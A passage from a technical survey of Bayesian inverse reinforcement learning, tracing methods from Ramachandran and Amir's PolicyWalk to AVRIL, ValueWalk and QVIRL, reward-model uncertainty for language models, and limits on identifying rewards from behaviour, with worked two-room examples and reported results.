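The rewards (1, 0) and (1, 1) now tie however often the demonstrator goes to A, because a is 1 in both. One trip to B breaks the tie in favour of (1, 1), and no number of later trips to A can reverse that. This is almost as all-or-nothing as the 2001 method, even though the demonstrator is assumed to make mistakes.

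The expression exp(βQ*) measures how well off the demonstrator is after an action, and only the denominator compares this with the alternatives. Adding 1 to the reward of every state does not change behaviour, but in this example it raises every Q-value by 10 and multiplies the weight by exp(20/9), or 9.2, for each observed action. Without the denominator, a uniform prior would therefore give a posterior concentrated near the highest rewards allowed. The distortion is smaller if β and the range of rewards are small.

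Two papers from 2011 write out the denominator. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis call the exponential term in the 2007 paper "ad hoc" and probably the weakest point of the approach. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present the complete formula as if it were Ramachandran and Amir's own. Bayesian IRL now usually means this corrected version.

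### The 2007 experiments

Ramachandran and Amir compared their method with Ng and Russell's on randomly generated MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states. They drew the true rewards from a Gaussian distribution and simulated two kinds of imperfect demonstrator. One learned by trial and error but stopped before its policy became optimal. The other planned only a fixed number of steps ahead, slightly fewer than the problem required. Neither followed the Boltzmann rule exactly, and the Bayesian method used a uniform prior instead of the true Gaussian, so the test did not depend on a perfectly specified model.

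The Bayesian method's estimated rewards were substantially closer to the true ones, and a policy based on them lost substantially less value under the true rewards. The second result is more informative, because any cautious estimate would have been closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's. The true rewards clustered around zero, and Ng and Russell's program often pushes rewards to their limits, as it did with (1, −1) in the two rooms.

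They also checked the posterior itself. In a 16-state MDP, they compared rewards sampled from the posterior with randomly generated rewards that had led the demonstrator to behave the same way. Scatter plots of two states' rewards from the two sets looked very similar. This comparison tests whether the reported uncertainty is right, which the average error does not measure, but they published it for only one small problem.

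The last experiment tested the Ising prior on adventure games. An agent explores a dungeon, collecting treasure and avoiding guards and traps. The state records its position and facts such as whether it has a key and whether a door is locked. States that differ in one such fact are neighbours and often have similar rewards. For example, once the agent has the treasure, it no longer matters whether the door is locked. Ramachandran and Amir generated games by filling dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge. The Ising prior gave significantly more accurate reward estimates than the uniform and Gaussian priors.

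Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis had less success with the 2007 method. On Ramachandran's advice, they started its sampling from the reward that Ng and Russell's program had found, and obtained only a small but consistent improvement on that reward. Other starting points generally gave worse results. They attributed this to an overly restrictive prior. The missing denominator may also have contributed, since they describe the method's sampling rule without it.

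### Older methods as most probable rewards

The MAP estimate, the reward at the highest point of the posterior, gives a way to compare Bayesian IRL with the older methods. The logarithm of the posterior is the log-likelihood plus the log-prior, and for a Laplace prior the log-prior is, apart from a constant,

−(1/2σ) Σ_s |R(s)|

This is Ng and Russell's penalty on absolute values, with a narrow prior corresponding to a large λ. On this basis, Ramachandran and Amir state a theorem, without proof, that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior if the demonstrator is optimal and the observer knows the complete policy.

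Only the penalty matches. The other half of Ng and Russell's objective is the sum of the margins by which the demonstrator's actions beat the next-best ones. Under the Boltzmann rule with two actions, however, the log-likelihood of a choice with margin m in Q-values is −log(1 + exp(−βm)), which levels off as m grows because widening an already large margin hardly raises the action's probability.

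In the two rooms, with β = 2/9, σ = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, the MAP estimate after one trip to A has a − b = 0.55, while Ng and Russell's program gives (1, −1), a difference of 2. The theorem still fails if the denominator is left out, because the maximum is then at a = b = 1 when the observer includes the demonstrator's actions in all three states, as a complete policy requires. The equivalence would be exact if the likelihood were proportional to the exponential of the summed margins, but that is a different model of the demonstrator.

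Choi and Kim extended the idea by replacing the log-likelihood with β times a general measure of how well a reward fits the behaviour, and they recast five earlier methods as MAP estimates. Besides the methods already described, the five include a game-theoretic one by Syed and Schapire and one by Neu and Szepesvári that matches the demonstrator's policy directly.

| Method | Measure of fit | Prior |
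|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell, from recorded trajectories | Demonstrator's value minus the best achievable value | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning, simplified | The same difference, or a squared version | Gaussian |
| Syed and Schapire | Learned policy's smallest lead over the demonstrator on any feature | Uniform |
| Neu and Szepesvári | Squared difference between observed and predicted action frequencies, with a minus sign | Uniform |
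| Maximum entropy | Log-probability of the recorded paths | Uniform |

Choi and Kim treat Ng and Russell's method as having a uniform prior because they consider the algorithm for recorded trajectories, which limits the weights but does not penalize them. Ramachandran and Amir's theorem concerns the algorithm that needs a complete policy.

The table shows which preferences each method builds in. But the exponential of any measure of fit minus a penalty can look like a posterior. Of the five measures, only the one for maximum entropy is the logarithm of a probability of behaviour. The first, for instance, is zero for both (1, 0) and (1, 1) after a trip to A, so those rewards tie again. After nine trips to A and one to B, it is higher for (1, 1), as is the formula without the denominator. The peak of such a function may be a useful estimate, but its width does not measure how uncertain the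 observer should be.

Choi and Kim also argued that the MAP estimate is better than the posterior mean, which Ramachandran and Amir had preferred. The mean averages over all rewards, including many that don't fit the behaviour, so it may not fit the behaviour either. Their example is a chain of five states with true rewards of 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, while the other always returns to the first state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to keep trying to move right. The observer sees the optimal action in every state and estimates only the first and last rewards, using bell-shaped priors centred on the true values. The best policy for the MAP estimate matches the demonstrator's, but the best policy for the mean stays in the first state.

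The example favours the MAP estimate more than it seems to. Choi and Kim restrict the rewards to the range from 0 to 1, and their priors, with a variance of 1, are nearly flat over that range. The priors still peak at the true values of 0.1 and 1, so the MAP estimate starts at the right answer. Their means are about 0.47 and 0.54, so the mean estimate starts near the middle of the range. With a uniform prior, the MAP estimate also gave the right policy, while the policy from the mean was wrong in two states.

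They then compared the two estimates on grids of 24 × 24 and 32 × 32 squares, using ten recordings of 50 steps each. The error in the table is the distance between the estimated and true feature weights for the 24 × 24 grid with 36 features.

| Prior | Error of posterior mean | Error of MAP estimate | Value lost using mean | Value lost using MAP estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.27 | 4.45 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
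| True Gaussian | 0.86 | 0.83 | 2.21 | 0.16 |

Choi and Kim conclude that the MAP estimate was consistently better than the posterior mean on both measures. With the Gaussian prior, it was better in all four settings where they ran both methods. But with the uniform prior, the MAP weights were further from the true weights in all four settings, and the policy was worse in one. Having the right prior mattered far more for recovering the weights than the choice between the posterior mean and the MAP estimate.

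The policy results are surprising, because Ramachandran and Amir had proved that planning for the mean reward gives the best expected performance under the posterior. If the prior and likelihood are right and the mean is accurate, the MAP estimate should not do better on average. The demonstrator in these tests was optimal and did not follow the Boltzmann rule, and the sampling may not have produced an accurate mean. Either could explain the result, as could chance, since each figure is an average over only ten sets of recordings.

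### Inverse reinforcement learning as preference elicitation

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis returned to the decision analyst's question of what a person prefers and by how much. They treated IRL as the same statistical problem, except that the observer cannot choose what to ask the person.

Their model has a prior over rewards and, for each reward, a prior over the policies that a demonstrator with that reward might follow. In the version they tested, the policy follows the Boltzmann rule and β has its own prior. Ramachandran and Amir had noted in a footnote that the evidence also depends on β, but they treated β as a fixed number for simplicity.

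Suppose the observer of the two rooms thinks β is equally likely to be 1/9, for a careless demonstrator, or 4/9, for a careful one. After three trips to A, the probability that the demonstrator is careful rises to 0.67, because a careless one would probably have gone to B at least once. The probabilities of the three rewards are then 0.832, 0.012 and 0.156. The reward (0, 1) is about six times as probable as in the earlier calculation, because a careless demonstrator who prefers B might still go to A three times.

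Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also prove that the transition probabilities cancel when the observer compares rewards using a given policy for each. If someone chooses the door to A but a draught blows it shut, only the choice is evidence about the reward. The outcome depends on the environment and would have been just as probable under any other reward. The observer still needs the transition probabilities to work out which policy goes with which reward.

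The framework allows preferences that can't be written as a discounted sum of rewards. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis give the example of someone who collects gold coins in a maze with traps. The person's utility is the logarithm of the number of coins if they get out, and zero otherwise, so the value of one more coin depends on how many they already have. A prior over utility functions can include this one, although Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis use ordinary discounted rewards in their algorithms and experiments.

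They tested the model on random MDPs and random mazes, with 100 runs for each setting. The learner estimated the reward and then followed the best policy for that estimate. By the demonstrator's true reward, this policy consistently did better than the demonstrator's own, even when the demonstrator was already close to optimal. The three methods they compared it with, including their version of the 2007 method, did not on average improve on the demonstrator. In the two-room example, a learner would do the same by watching someone go to A 88% of the time, inferring that A is better, and always going there.

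The simulated demonstrators followed the Boltzmann rule exactly, as the model assumes. If a person has a systematic bias, such as always underestimating how long a route will take, the reward inferred by the same method could wrongly include that bias as a preference.

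## Computing the posterior, from PolicyWalk to variational methods

With three candidate rewards, an observer can work out the posterior by hand. But if each of 64 states can have any reward in a range, the candidates fill a 64-dimensional space, and even a coarse grid with ten values per state has 10⁶⁴ points. Bayes' rule gives the posterior at any one point, up to the constant P(O). Even that takes a lot of computation, because the likelihood depends on Q*, and finding Q* for each new reward requires solving the MDP. Later methods differ mainly in how they avoid solving it.

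### PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, is a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method. Such methods take random steps through a space, following rules that make the time spent in each region proportional to its probability. The visited points serve as samples from the posterior, and their average estimates the posterior mean.

PolicyWalk moves on a grid of reward functions with spacing δ. It starts at a random point, finds the best policy for that reward, and then repeats four steps:

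1. Pick a neighbouring point on the grid at random as the proposed reward.
2. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under the proposed reward. For a fixed policy these are linear in the rewards, so this step needs no planning. If no other action beats the policy's choice in any state, the policy is still optimal.
3. If some action does beat it, repair the policy with policy iteration, a standard planning method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. The new best policy usually differs only slightly from the old one, so a few rounds are enough.
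4. Divide the posterior density of the proposed reward by that of the current one. If the ratio is at least 1, move. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio, or stay and count the current reward again.

In the two-room world, suppose δ is 0.2, the observer has seen one trip to A, and the walk is at (0.5, 0.4). At the proposed point, (0.5, 0.6), going to A is still worth 4.5, but going to B is now worth 5.4, so the program repairs the policy. With β = 2/9 and a uniform prior, the probability of the observed trip falls from 0.55 to 0.45, and the program accepts the move with probability 0.82. If the observer had seen ten trips to A, the program would accept the move with probability 0.14.

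### How quickly does the walk converge?

Because each step is small, successive samples are nearly identical, and the walk may take a very long time to cover the whole posterior. But Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior and N states, PolicyWalk comes within ε of the posterior in on the order of N² log(1/ε) steps, provided that R_max, the largest reward allowed, is at most on the order of 1/N.

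The proof relies on a 1993 result by Applegate and Kannan about random walks in a cube. If L is the steepest slope of the log-density, and c is the most by which the log-density falls short of being concave, the number of steps is at most of the order of

N² R_max² L² e^(2c) log(1/ε)

A concave log-density does not have separate peaks with valleys between them. In other densities, deeper valleys can keep a walk stuck on one peak for longer, which is why c appears in an exponent.

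Q-values always lie between −R_max/(1−γ) and R_max/(1−γ). From this, Ramachandran and Amir conclude that c is at most 2βN R_max/(1−γ). If R_max shrinks like 1/N, the factors of N cancel and the bound on c stays constant. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the likelihood, but the theorem still holds when it is included, because this at most doubles the bound. The proof also uses N for the number of observed actions, so it covers only about one observation per state. The bound grows in proportion to the number of observations.

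The condition on R_max is a bigger problem. The posterior depends on β times the Q-values, so shrinking the rewards with β fixed makes every demonstrator look almost random. Ramachandran and Amir call the condition "not really a restriction" because multiplying all rewards by a constant afterwards leaves the optimal policy unchanged, which is true but doesn't keep the posterior the same.

Suppose the two rooms belong to a world with 100 states, so R_max drops from 1 to 0.01. Ten trips to A are 485 million times as probable under (1, 0) as under (0, 1), but only 1.22 times as probable under (0.01, 0) as under (0, 0.01). Multiplying the posterior mean by 100 at the end doesn't recover the lost evidence.

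Raising β by the same factor of 100 would restore it, but c would then grow in proportion to N again. With the original values of β = 2/9, R_max = 1 and γ = 0.9, the factor e^(2c) can be as large as e^(8.9N), which is about 4 × 10³⁸ for ten states.

The theorem therefore guarantees fast sampling only when all the observations together change the relative probability of any two rewards by no more than a constant factor that doesn't depend on the number of states. The walk may still be fast in other cases, since the theorem gives only an upper bound on sampling time, and the 2007 experiments went up to 1,000 states. But when demonstrations are informative, PolicyWalk's speed has to be measured.

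### AVRIL: fitting a distribution instead of sampling

Michini and How (2012), in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, kept the sampling but reduced the computation. They pointed out that demonstrations often cover only a small part of a large state space and provide little information about rewards elsewhere. Their version concentrates on states similar to those the demonstrator visited, and it converged substantially faster while finding equally good solutions.

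In problems that need neural networks, though, finding the Q-values for a single reward can take hours, and MCMC would have to do it thousands of times. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) therefore uses variational inference instead of sampling. Variational inference starts with a simple type of distribution, such as a normal distribution, and adjusts its parameters to bring it as close as possible to the posterior. This is an optimization problem, which neural-network software handles well.

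Their method, AVRIL, trains two networks together. One outputs the mean and variance of the reward for each state, or for each state and action, which together define a distribution q. The other outputs Q-values. Training maximizes the sum, over all recorded steps, of

log P(a | s) − KL(q, prior) + λ log q(Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′))

The first term is the Boltzmann log-probability of the demonstrator's action, and the second penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the prior. The third connects the two networks. By the Bellman equation, Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′) is the reward implied by the Q-values for that step, and this term requires it to be reasonably probable under q. The user sets λ.

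AVRIL has no planning loop, so training takes minutes. It also learns from recorded data alone, without a model of the environment. This suits medicine, because a partly trained program can't safely experiment on patients. On intensive-care records, AVRIL predicted doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics more accurately than the imitation methods Chan and van der Schaar compared it with. The reward it inferred for ventilating a patient rose as the patient's blood oxygen fell.

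The weak point is the second network, which stores only one set of Q-values. These imply one reward function, so a high λ narrows q around that reward, while a low λ lets q move back towards the prior. The width of q therefore depends on λ as well as on the evidence. Chan and van der Schaar themselves call training a single Q-network alongside a whole distribution of rewards "theoretically suspect".

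### Learning the likelihood from other tasks

*KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) went back to sampling but removed Q-values from the likelihood. The method requires records from earlier tasks whose rewards are known, such as treatments by clinicians who wrote down their goals. It uses these records to estimate how probable an action is under a candidate reward, giving more weight to those in which a demonstrator with a similar reward took a similar action in a similar state.

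On a 2 × 2 grid, this gave a posterior more tightly concentrated around the true reward than PolicyWalk or AVRIL did. On a 5 × 5 grid with a separate reward for each square, the posterior mean put the highest reward in the correct corner but was wrong in some other squares. This kind of estimate works poorly with many unknowns, so for a simulation of sepsis treatment Mandyam and colleagues compressed 46 patient measurements and the treatment into three features. With these features and fewer than 1,000 observed steps, the method generally lost less value than AVRIL.

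They also proved that the posterior converges on the set of rewards that explain the behaviour equally well. The proof requires unlimited data from earlier tasks whose rewards cover all possible rewards. The experiments used two to four earlier tasks, so the theorem has little bearing on them, and a narrow posterior could also reflect overconfidence.

### ValueWalk: sampling Q-values

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to sample the true posterior without planning and without extra data. Going from rewards to optimal Q-values is hard, but the reverse takes a single line of arithmetic:

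R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ_s′ T(s,a,s′) max_a′ Q(s′,a′)

Their algorithm, ValueWalk, therefore proposes Q-values and computes the rewards from them using the Bellman equation. It uses the Q-values to compute the likelihood and the rewards to compute the prior.

When rewards depend only on the state, the algorithm only needs to propose state values. It can compute the rewards and action probabilities from them without searching for a best policy. Suppose it proposes 6 for room A and 4 for room B. An agent stays in its room forever, so the rewards are 6 − 0.9 × 6 = 0.6 and 4 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.4. From the start state, going to A is worth 5.4 and going to B is worth 3.6, so with β = 2/9 the probability of going to A is 0.60.

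The density needs a correction factor because equal volumes of Q-values do not correspond to equal volumes of rewards. In practice, leaving it out made no significant difference to the samples.

These calculations are also easy to differentiate, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which uses the slope of the density to propose long moves that are still likely to be accepted. Bajgar and colleagues measured the time per effective sample, which accounts for the similarity between successive samples. They also tested a version of PolicyWalk that uses HMC.

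| States in the grid | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with HMC | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
| 36 | 9.00 s | 4.18 s | 0.71 s |
| 144 | 246.43 s | 18.44 s | 0.77 s |

With 144 states, PolicyWalk would need nearly three days to produce a thousand effective samples, and ValueWalk about 13 minutes. HMC accounts for a 13-fold speedup and the switch to Q-values for a further 24-fold speedup. On the smallest grid, where the samples were compared directly, PolicyWalk and ValueWalk produced matching posteriors.

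AVRIL's posterior on the same small grid was much too narrow, and it gave extremely low probability to the true rewards of both the goal and a dangerous square. In three standard control problems, including landing a simulated spacecraft, ValueWalk needed fewer demonstrations than AVRIL to match the demonstrator. Training took 2 to 19 hours for ValueWalk and 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL.

Some researchers still sample rewards directly and accept the computation that planning requires. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) handles recordings from demonstrators who may want different things, without fixing the number of demonstrator types in advance. The computation grows with the number of recordings and the number of types, so the method spreads the work over parallel processors.

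### QVIRL

In August 2026, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues combined ValueWalk's change of variable with AVRIL's speed in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, QVIRL, fits a normal distribution to the optimal Q-values, so it keeps the uncertainty that AVRIL drops.

For each state and action, QVIRL's neural network outputs a mean and standard deviation for the Q-value, along with a short list of numbers describing the pair. The more similar two pairs' lists are, the more strongly QVIRL correlates their Q-values. The correlations matter because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state leaves the demonstrator's choice probabilities unchanged. Behaviour can therefore determine the difference between two Q-values in the same state while leaving both very uncertain.

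The Bellman equation takes a maximum over actions, and the maximum of several normal variables is not normal. QVIRL therefore approximates it with a method Charles Clark published in 1961, which takes the variables two at a time and replaces each pair's maximum with a normal variable of the same mean and variance. Under this approximation, the rewards are also normally distributed.

The other approximation concerns the likelihood, since the Boltzmann rule has to be averaged over uncertain Q-values. With two actions whose Q-values differ by m on average, with variance v, QVIRL uses

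P(better action) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−βm / √(1 + 3β²v/π²)))

In the two rooms with rewards of 1 and 0, m is 9 and the probability of going to A is 0.88 if v is zero. If the difference has a standard deviation of 9, the probability falls to 0.79.

Bajgar and colleagues tested the posterior on 100 random 8 × 8 grids. The demonstrator provided five recordings of at most five steps, so at least 39 of the 64 squares were missing from the data. They used 5,000 ValueWalk samples per grid as the reference. They gave AVRIL a model of the environment and chose its λ to match the reference as closely as possible.

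| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Demonstrator's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Distance from ValueWalk's distribution of rewards | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's predicted actions | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

A 90% interval should contain the truth about 90% of the time. QVIRL's intervals do, while AVRIL's contain it only about half the time. However, the last row shows that QVIRL's predictions of the demonstrator's actions were almost as far from the reference as AVRIL's.

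A separate test on a 3 × 3 grid shows how much AVRIL depends on λ. At λ = 0.1, its posterior was essentially the prior, and at 0.5, its uncertainty about nearly every state vanished. At 0.2, its standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where the reference standard deviations were between 40 and 64.

The demonstrator in these grids followed the Boltzmann rule with exactly the β that the methods assumed, so the grids test the computation but not the model of the demonstrator. When the researchers gave QVIRL the wrong β, a slight underestimate generally did less harm than an overestimate, in line with the advice of Ghosal and colleagues. With few demonstrations, a β below the true value even gave the best results.

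#### Acting on the posterior

On the same 100 grids, the researchers derived two policies from each posterior, one that does best on average and a risk-averse one that does best in the worst tenth of cases. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and the best policy for the true reward scores 100. The last column gives the average return over the worst tenth of cases under ValueWalk's posterior.

| Policy | Return under the true reward | Return in the worst tenth of cases |
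|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, average | 75.4 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, risk-averse | 75.8 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, average | 70.8 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, risk-averse | 66.9 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, average | −22.2 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, risk-averse | 36.7 | 14.0 |
| Best policy for the true reward | 100 | −4.1 |

QVIRL comes close to ValueWalk on the true reward, while AVRIL's ordinary policy does worse than moving at random. Risk aversion raised QVIRL's return in the worst cases by only 0.7 points, far less than the margin of error, and lowered its true return by about four points. Bajgar and colleagues suspect that QVIRL captures the extremes of the posterior less well than its centre. The last row looks odd because the best policy for the true reward crosses squares that no demonstration covers, and an observer who has seen only 25 steps can't rule out that those squares are terrible.

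Uncertainty can also guide the choice of further demonstrations. In the active-learning tests, the program picked the starting state for each new demonstration. On grids, QVIRL learned almost as much as ValueWalk from up to 30 demonstrations chosen this way, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten. In the spacecraft problem, QVIRL's choices were substantially better than random ones.

#### Learning from pixels

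QVIRL is the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw images. It trained on 20 recorded games each of Pong and Space Invaders, with stacks of four 84 × 84-pixel greyscale frames as input. It scored 19.7 in Pong, where the maximum is 21, and 701 in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong method that learns a single set of Q-values, scored 20.0 and 740. Directly copying the demonstrator's actions gave 19.1 and 597, and AVRIL scored −5.2 and 658.

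QVIRL played about as well as a good method without a posterior. It was also much better at predicting actions in games outside its training data, partly because its predictions are less confident when its Q-values are uncertain.

It is unknown whether QVIRL's uncertainty about rewards is accurate in these games, because no method can yet sample the true posterior there. It may be inaccurate because the user has to set the weight of the prior term, which QVIRL estimates from samples of states in larger problems. On small grids, Bayes' rule fixes the balance between the likelihood and the prior. For Pong and Space Invaders, the researchers also designed the prior by hand, with different settings for each game.

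Still, games with image inputs are far larger problems than the small MDPs that Bayesian IRL was limited to a few years earlier. The largest practical applications, such as Google Maps, continue to use point estimates.

### Reward models for language models

Reward models for chatbots avoid the planning problem because, when a person compares two answers, the Boltzmann rule needs only the rewards of those answers, not Q-values. Chan and van der Schaar credit Brown and Niekum with bringing the same shortcut to Bayesian IRL in 2019 by having people compare recorded demonstrations. But the posterior over the billions of weights in a chatbot's reward model is impossible to compute exactly, and developers usually train a single set of weights.

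A single reward model outputs scores with no indication of which are unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) explains that as the chatbot changes during training, it produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If the reward model scores some of these answers too highly, training pushes the chatbot towards them.

A common remedy is to train an ensemble of reward models and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also lists dropout, which switches off random parts of one network to obtain varied predictions, and cautious lower estimates of the reward. Developers can also approximate the posterior over the weights. According to the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), the resulting uncertainty can serve directly as a penalty during training. *Approximated Variational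 Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) adapts AVRIL's approach. By 2026 there were enough methods that *RewardUQ* (2026) and *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) each set out to unify them.

The amount of computation needed remains an obstacle. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* considers ensembles too demanding for large models that keep learning during training, and instead gives each score an interval calibrated on held-out data. The intervals' error rate is guaranteed only for answers that resemble the held-out data, and a chatbot's answers tend to stop resembling that data as the chatbot changes.

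In *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, Feng and Fu (2025) study a learner that samples from a full posterior based on comparisons. Like ValueWalk, the learner keeps its posterior over value functions and derives rewards from them with the Bellman equation. Feng and Fu prove that its total loss grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Their result concerns how many comparisons the learner needs, not how to draw posterior samples for a large language model.

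An ensemble resembles a posterior with all its probability on a handful of points. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayes' rule to weight those points. Each point is a reward model that scores a partly finished solution to a reasoning problem by estimating the chance that a language model will reach the right answer from there. If the language model succeeded in 12 of 16 attempts, a reward model that predicted 75% gains weight over one that predicted 40%. For new problems, where there are no attempts to count, another network predicts the weights.

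Qiao and colleagues then multiply each weight by exp(−r/τ), where r is the reward model's score and τ is a constant. Three equally weighted scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 average 0.6, but with τ = 0.3 the weighted average drops to 0.43. This counteracts the tendency of reward models to score too highly when the model that produced the training attempts was stronger than the one now solving the problems. The adjustment is deliberately pessimistic and is not based on evidence, so the final weights are not an ordinary posterior. The weights also describe uncertainty about whether an answer will be correct, which is easier to check than what a person wants.

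## What behaviour cannot reveal about a reward

Even the exact posterior can leave the reward unknown or favour the wrong one, and better algorithms only bring a computed posterior closer to it. Some rewards predict identical behaviour, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. An observer who doesn't know how a person turns preferences into actions can't even tell the person's likes from their dislikes. If the assumed model of the demonstrator is wrong, more data can make the observer more confident in the wrong reward.

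### Rewards that predict the same behaviour

In the two-room world, someone with rewards (1, 1) picks a room at random, and so does someone with rewards (0, 0). If the observer starts out thinking (1, 1) is twice as probable as (0, 0), it is still twice as probable after a million trips. Behaviour can't change the ratio between the probabilities of rewards that have the same likelihood, so that ratio always comes from the prior.

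Ng, Russell and their colleague Daishi Harada described a much larger family of equivalent rewards in 1999. Potential-based shaping starts from any function Φ that gives each state a number, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the additions sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

because every later Φ appears twice with opposite signs. All paths from the same state change by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. The differences between Q-values don't change either, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes the same mistakes as before.

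Suppose the rewards are (1, 0), and let Φ be 10 in room B and 0 elsewhere. The shaped reward gives 9 for entering B and then −1 for every step there. From the start, going to B is still worth 9 − 9 = 0. An observer therefore can't tell someone who is neutral about room B from someone who loves arriving there and hates staying.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much remains open for a demonstrator who follows the maximum causal entropy model. They let the reward depend on the state and the action, and assume that the observer knows the policy, the transition probabilities, β and γ exactly. For any function v that gives each state a value, exactly one reward produces both the observed policy π and those values:

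R(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s,a,s′) v(s′)

The observer can choose v freely, so the policy contains no information about how good any state is overall. Counting unknowns also shows this freedom. With three states and two actions, there are six rewards to find, but the policy supplies only one independent probability per state, which leaves three numbers free, one for each state.

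The posterior stays as wide as the prior in every direction that behaviour can't constrain, so a narrow prior can make the result look more certain than the evidence warrants. Ortega (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*. When an agent's change in behaviour is exactly a Bayesian update, that change reveals how strongly the agent favours some actions over others but not the absolute level of reward.

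### What a second environment adds

Cao and colleagues also prove that observing a second demonstrator with the same reward but a different discount factor or a sufficiently different environment can determine the reward up to a constant, which is the best possible result.

In the example, the choice of a second person with γ = 0.5 distinguishes the plain reward from the shaped one. Under the plain reward, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. Under the shaped reward, A is still worth 1, but B is worth 9 − 1 = 8, because the unpleasant later steps count for little with this discount factor. The start state's reward remains unknown, since nobody returns there and it adds the same amount to both choices. The theorem's conditions exclude such cases.

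The two situations also have to differ enough. Cao and colleagues warn that if both give nearly the same equations, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the estimated reward. If the second discount factor were 0.89 instead of 0.5, an error in the measured preferences would distort the estimate of a − b about nine times as much.

A single environment can be enough to identify the reward if the observer knows that rewards depend only on the state and the person has a richer set of actions. Suppose each room has a door back to the start, where the reward is known to be 0. With β = 2/9, someone in room A stays there 55% of the time if their rewards are (1, 1) and 50% of the time if they are (0, 0). Behaviour now distinguishes the two rewards, but it takes about 600 such choices to make the true one twenty times as probable as the other.

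A deadline can also help identify the reward. A person with one step left cares only about the immediate reward, while a person with many steps left also cares about where an action leads. Comparing their choices separates these motives if the reward stays the same over time, the observer knows the reward at the end, and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied patterns of state visits.

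### When the ambiguity matters

In the forum discussion *IRL in General Environments*, one commenter points out that a Bayesian agent will never become certain of a utility function that behaviour can't identify. Another asks why the agent would need that certainty if it is certain about the policy.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, list the changes to a reward that would leave each kind of evidence the same, and the changes that would leave the result of each use of the reward the same. The evidence is sufficient for a use if every change that leaves the evidence the same also leaves the result of that use the same.

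Boltzmann-rational behaviour determines the reward except for two kinds of change, shaping and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. For example, if a hallway is wet half the time, a reward of 100 for a wet floor and −100 for a dry one has the same effect on behaviour as no reward for either.

Perfectly optimal behaviour leaves more uncertainty about the reward than noisy behaviour does, because a demonstrator who never makes mistakes doesn't show how bad the mistakes would have been. If the demonstrator in the two rooms is noisy, an observer who knows β can eventually work out a − b from the frequency of trips to B.

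These ambiguities don't matter if a robot needs only an optimal policy for the same environment, because all the rewards that fit the complete behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator have the same optimal policies there. In a new environment, their optimal policies may differ. If someone fixes the leak in the hallway and the floor is always dry, one reward now gives −100 for walking through and the other gives 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities have changed, redistribution can give an action any average reward. This result holds only if rewards can vary with the next state. If they depend only on the current state and action, shaping can still lead to different optimal policies.

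### Maximizers and minimizers

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the earlier assumption that the observer knows how the demonstrator chooses actions. It describes a person by a reward R and a planner p, which maps any reward to a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and bad habits. The observer knows the environment and the person's complete policy π, and looks for pairs (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

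Every reward can be paired with a planner that produces π, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π. Each pair also has an opposite that produces the same behaviour. For example, someone who perfectly maximizes R behaves exactly like someone who perfectly minimizes −R. A person who always goes to room A may like the room and reliably choose what they like, or hate it and reliably choose what they hate.

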